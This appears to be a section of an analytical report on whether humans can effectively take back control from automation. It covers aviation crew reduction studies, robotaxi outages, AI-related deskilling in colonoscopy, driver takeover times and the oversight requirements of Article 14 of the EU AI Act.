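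Rehearsals can test these arrangements only if they simulate full load. On the day of the British failure, NATS's conference-call system could not cope with all the airlines and airports that needed information, and some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. The panel thought realistic testing would have exposed the call system's weakness. A report on an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, had criticised the lack of joint planning, and the panel called for regular rehearsals across the industry.

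San Francisco's agencies want similar exercises for driverless fleets, with requirements that increase with the number of cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo could replay the requests of 20 December in a simulation with its current staff, twice as many cars and a failing mobile network, and measure how long the last car waits for a response. Sending one car through a dark intersection would prove very little.

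## Whether a person can still take over: smaller flight crews and lost skills

Waymo could send staff to a stranded robotaxi, but an airliner in cruise can rely only on the people aboard. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls for hours while the other sleeps, with more automation to compensate. That works only if the pilot left alone can cope and the sleeping one can return in time to help. Similarly, doctors who use AI every day may gradually lose the ability to do the same work without it.

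### What the second pilot does

European rules require at least two pilots on jet airliners. One flies, which in cruise mostly means managing the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight and checks the first pilot's actions. Either pilot can also take over if the other becomes incapacitated. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, makes this point in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions.

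The second pilot independently checks the first pilot's judgement, but not always the data. The first officer's instruments on the Ethiopian 737 MAX had their own sensor, but a counterfeit satellite signal could show both pilots the same false position. Tiredness can also affect both pilots at once. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots questioned by the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, had experienced "microsleeps" (very short, involuntary sleeps). Pilots who worry about fatigue may have been more likely to answer.

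Suppose a tired pilot is asleep for 1% of a six-hour cruise, or about three and a half minutes. If two pilots nod off independently, they are both asleep for only about two seconds. Pilots who have flown the same overnight shift probably don't nod off independently, so the benefit of a second pilot is smaller than this suggests, but it could still be large.

### The case for a one-pilot cruise

Under the proposal, which regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing and would take turns sleeping during cruise. Airlines now carry extra pilots on the longest flights so that the crew can rest, and the proposal would let them carry fewer. A more distant idea is to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

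Manufacturers argue that aircraft are already highly automated and that new systems could support a pilot flying alone. Cruise is usually quiet, and pilots who flew it alone in a simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Pilots already fly alone for short periods under European guidance, which lets a colleague nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to recover.

Planned sleep might also be safer than accidental sleep. According to Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an ALPA lawyer said that Airbus presents flying its A350 with one pilot during cruise as a remedy for fatigue in some parts of the world. The union answers that those places need better rest rules.

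Unions describe the idea as cost-cutting. The European study described below predicted little economic benefit, but it assumed limits on pilots' working hours would not change. If regulators let two pilots fly longer routes because they could sleep on the way, airlines could save much more.

### What the European study examined

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents a risk study that EASA commissioned and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led. The study compared how two pilots handle about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, with what would happen if one pilot were asleep. It drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

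One hazard is that a pilot flying alone becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. A pilot can see a colleague sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask a question. A camera can measure how far the eyelids have closed, but sunglasses or poor light may prevent this. Software that looks for odd inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

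Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. They would then discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a fellow pilot took in the experiment, and they might miss subtler problems. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Such collapses are rare. Rutten and colleagues estimate the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, and airlines ran 1,000 flights a day with five hours of one-pilot cruise on each, a pilot flying alone would collapse somewhere in the fleet about once every 200 days. The automation would then have to keep the aircraft stable and wake the other pilot.

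Cross-checking is harder to automate. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces a second pilot's cross-checks. They also note that failures without an alarm, such as GPS spoofing, are the hardest to detect.

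Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots average a little over two hours between them and the one-pilot shifts in the study lasted two and a half hours.

The study concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying one-pilot cruise is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. Since the manufacturers want to remove an existing safeguard, it is reasonable to expect them to provide the missing evidence.

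### Waking up to an engine fire

People think less clearly just after waking. Earlier research suggests this state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on five crews in an A320 simulator (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*).

The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m., and at 6:30 a.m. the first officer of each crew was allowed to sleep in the cockpit. After 67 minutes, three crews received news that the destination airport had closed, and the captain woke the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the news. In the other two crews, the first officer had the full rest period, and the same fire started 40 minutes after the rest ended.

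Both groups completed the measured steps at similar speeds. But one of the three woken first officers did not feel fit to act, so the captain dealt with the fire alone and reported that it took more effort. The researchers had hoped to test ten crews twice each but could not recruit enough pilots. With only three crews in one group and two in the other, the experiment could have missed even a large effect. It is also weak evidence about harder decisions, because pilots have a practised procedure for an engine fire.

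Captains felt more tired and bored while alone than before or after, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start probably contributed, though real night flights are tiring too.

A rule could bar the waking pilot from taking part until fully alert, but pilots in the A350 simulator found a fixed waiting period hard to follow, especially if the captain was the one waking. Leaving the decision to the waking pilot is no better, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

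Sudden loss of cabin pressure gives a pilot the least time to take over. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

### What EASA decided and what the unions want

EASA accepted the conclusion and said that cockpit technology has to develop further before the agency explores one-pilot cruise. It had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The 2026 edition of EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* lists the rulemaking task under the new name "smart cockpits" and puts it on hold. The task's status could change again, because a fully revised plan is due to apply from 2027, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum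 to Volume I* (2025).

EASA wants manufacturers to prove the new technology in two-pilot cockpits first. This is sensible because if a drowsiness monitor raises a false alarm or misses a sleeping pilot, the other pilot can correct the mistake, and the airline learns how often these errors happen.

Research continues despite the pause. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for years. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a project called RESPONSE that aims to detect when a pilot is incapacitated and help bring a single-pilot aircraft back safely.

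Pilots' unions oppose the idea in any form. IFALPA, their international federation, argued in a paper for the UN's aviation agency that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot make up for removing one of the pilots. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), an article that ALPA reprinted from a medical journal, says that medical risk assessment for pilots relies on the second pilot as a main safeguard, so regulators would need a new way to decide who is fit to fly.

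The unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the study supports the unions' specific objections about incapacitation and cross-checking. It doesn't support the claim that automation can never replace a second pilot. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots acknowledge that the study is "not a final verdict".

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

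A pilot who takes back the controls must also still have the skill to fly. One of the few direct measurements of skill after people start using AI comes from medicine. Endoscopists pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video, and earlier research found that it helps doctors detect more adenomas.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The Decoder reports that the comparison covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists.

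Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, doctors working without AI found at least one in 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the drop, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months, so something else could have changed at the same time. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but workload is harder to rule out. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study also involved only one AI system, and less experienced doctors might respond differently.

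Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have had their skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively without it. A reminder might fix that quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

A better test would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, keep their workloads similar, and measure both groups' unaided detection at regular intervals. Switching the AI off for a few months would then show whether detection recovers. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI destroys skill.

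### Hands on the controls

Takeover times can look short because many experiments measure only the time until the person touches the controls. In a 2017 driving-simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. An average would hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash if the car allows ten seconds for the takeover.

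Driving well again takes longer. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. In another simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse, so a fast reaction can mean that the driver had too little warning.

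| What researchers measured | Time |
|---|---|
| Driver resumes control, no emergency | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds |
| Driver steers steadily again | About 35 to 40 seconds |
| Pilot notices a colleague's subtle incapacitation | 30 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Impaired thinking after waking | Up to 35 minutes |

These figures come from different tasks, so adding them together would not be meaningful. They show that a person can regain control in seconds but takes much longer to regain full ability. A driver can also hold the lane perfectly without knowing why the car signaled them to take over, so steady steering does not prove that the driver understands the situation.

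The same gap appears in real accidents. On the ferry Marco Polo, the third officer took over the watch without realising that the chart display had lost its satellite position. On Ethiopian flight 302, the captain was pulling on the control column within seconds, but the crew never connected the failed sensor with the trim. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. In the A320 simulator, woken crews said they found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had missed more than an hour of the flight.

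### What makes a takeover realistic

A person can take over only if there is enough time to notice the problem, reach the controls, understand the situation and act. Suppose a sleeping pilot needs two minutes to reach the seat and another eight to become alert and hear a briefing. That pilot can help with a slow fuel leak but not with a fault that needs a decision within five minutes. Either the other pilot must handle that fault alone or the aircraft must handle it automatically. For loss of cabin pressure, the study assumed that the aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, in line with Bainbridge's view that very fast failures need an automatic response.

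Early warning creates some of that time. In the simulated medical emergency, pilots who expected the situation to get worse and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. The pilots chose when to wake their colleague, so those who did it early may simply have been better at managing their work, but calling for help while things are still calm takes little effort. An automated system can also warn people early, by alerting them when it nears the limits of what it can handle rather than after it has failed.

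Everyone also has to know who has control. To make this clear, one pilot says "I have control" and the other confirms it. When a pilot has just woken, the crew need to agree on what that pilot may decide. For example, the waking pilot could read out a checklist at once but leave the choice of airport to the other pilot until after a briefing. The briefing should cover what has changed and what the automation is doing, because the displays may not make either obvious.

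Regular practice without AI maintains the skill, but in medicine it can put patients at risk, because the doctor may miss an adenoma that the AI would have found. Practising on recorded videos avoids that risk but doesn't exercise the doctor's handling of the camera. A doctor can also search a section of bowel unaided and then check it again with the AI on, which takes longer but protects the patient.

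Hospitals also need enough cases to notice a decline. A doctor with a true detection rate of 28% would find adenomas in about 28 of 100 patients, but chance alone would often move that number by four or five. A fall to 22 would therefore be weak evidence that the doctor's skill had declined, and convincing evidence would require several hundred unaided procedures. Combining results from a whole department would reveal a general decline sooner.

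### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This category includes many AI tools for hiring and for running critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

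These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, it has postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum time for a takeover, and it doesn't require overseers to practise without the AI or show how many of the AI's errors they catch. Apart from the rule on identifying people, it doesn't require a check independent of the system's own data. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but overseers can lose their skills after they are appointed. Regulators could still read "effectively" as requiring evidence from tests. If they don't, a stop button and a warning about automation bias might be enough to comply, even if the overseer rarely notices an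 error.

The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European army's version of Patriot or Maven. It applies to civil aviation only indirectly, through rules that EASA is writing in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had published initial proposals and was working out how to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA plans to issue the first of these rules in 2027. The rules could fill some gaps in Article 14, for example by requiring manufacturers to show in a simulator that ordinary pilots can take over in the time the system allows.
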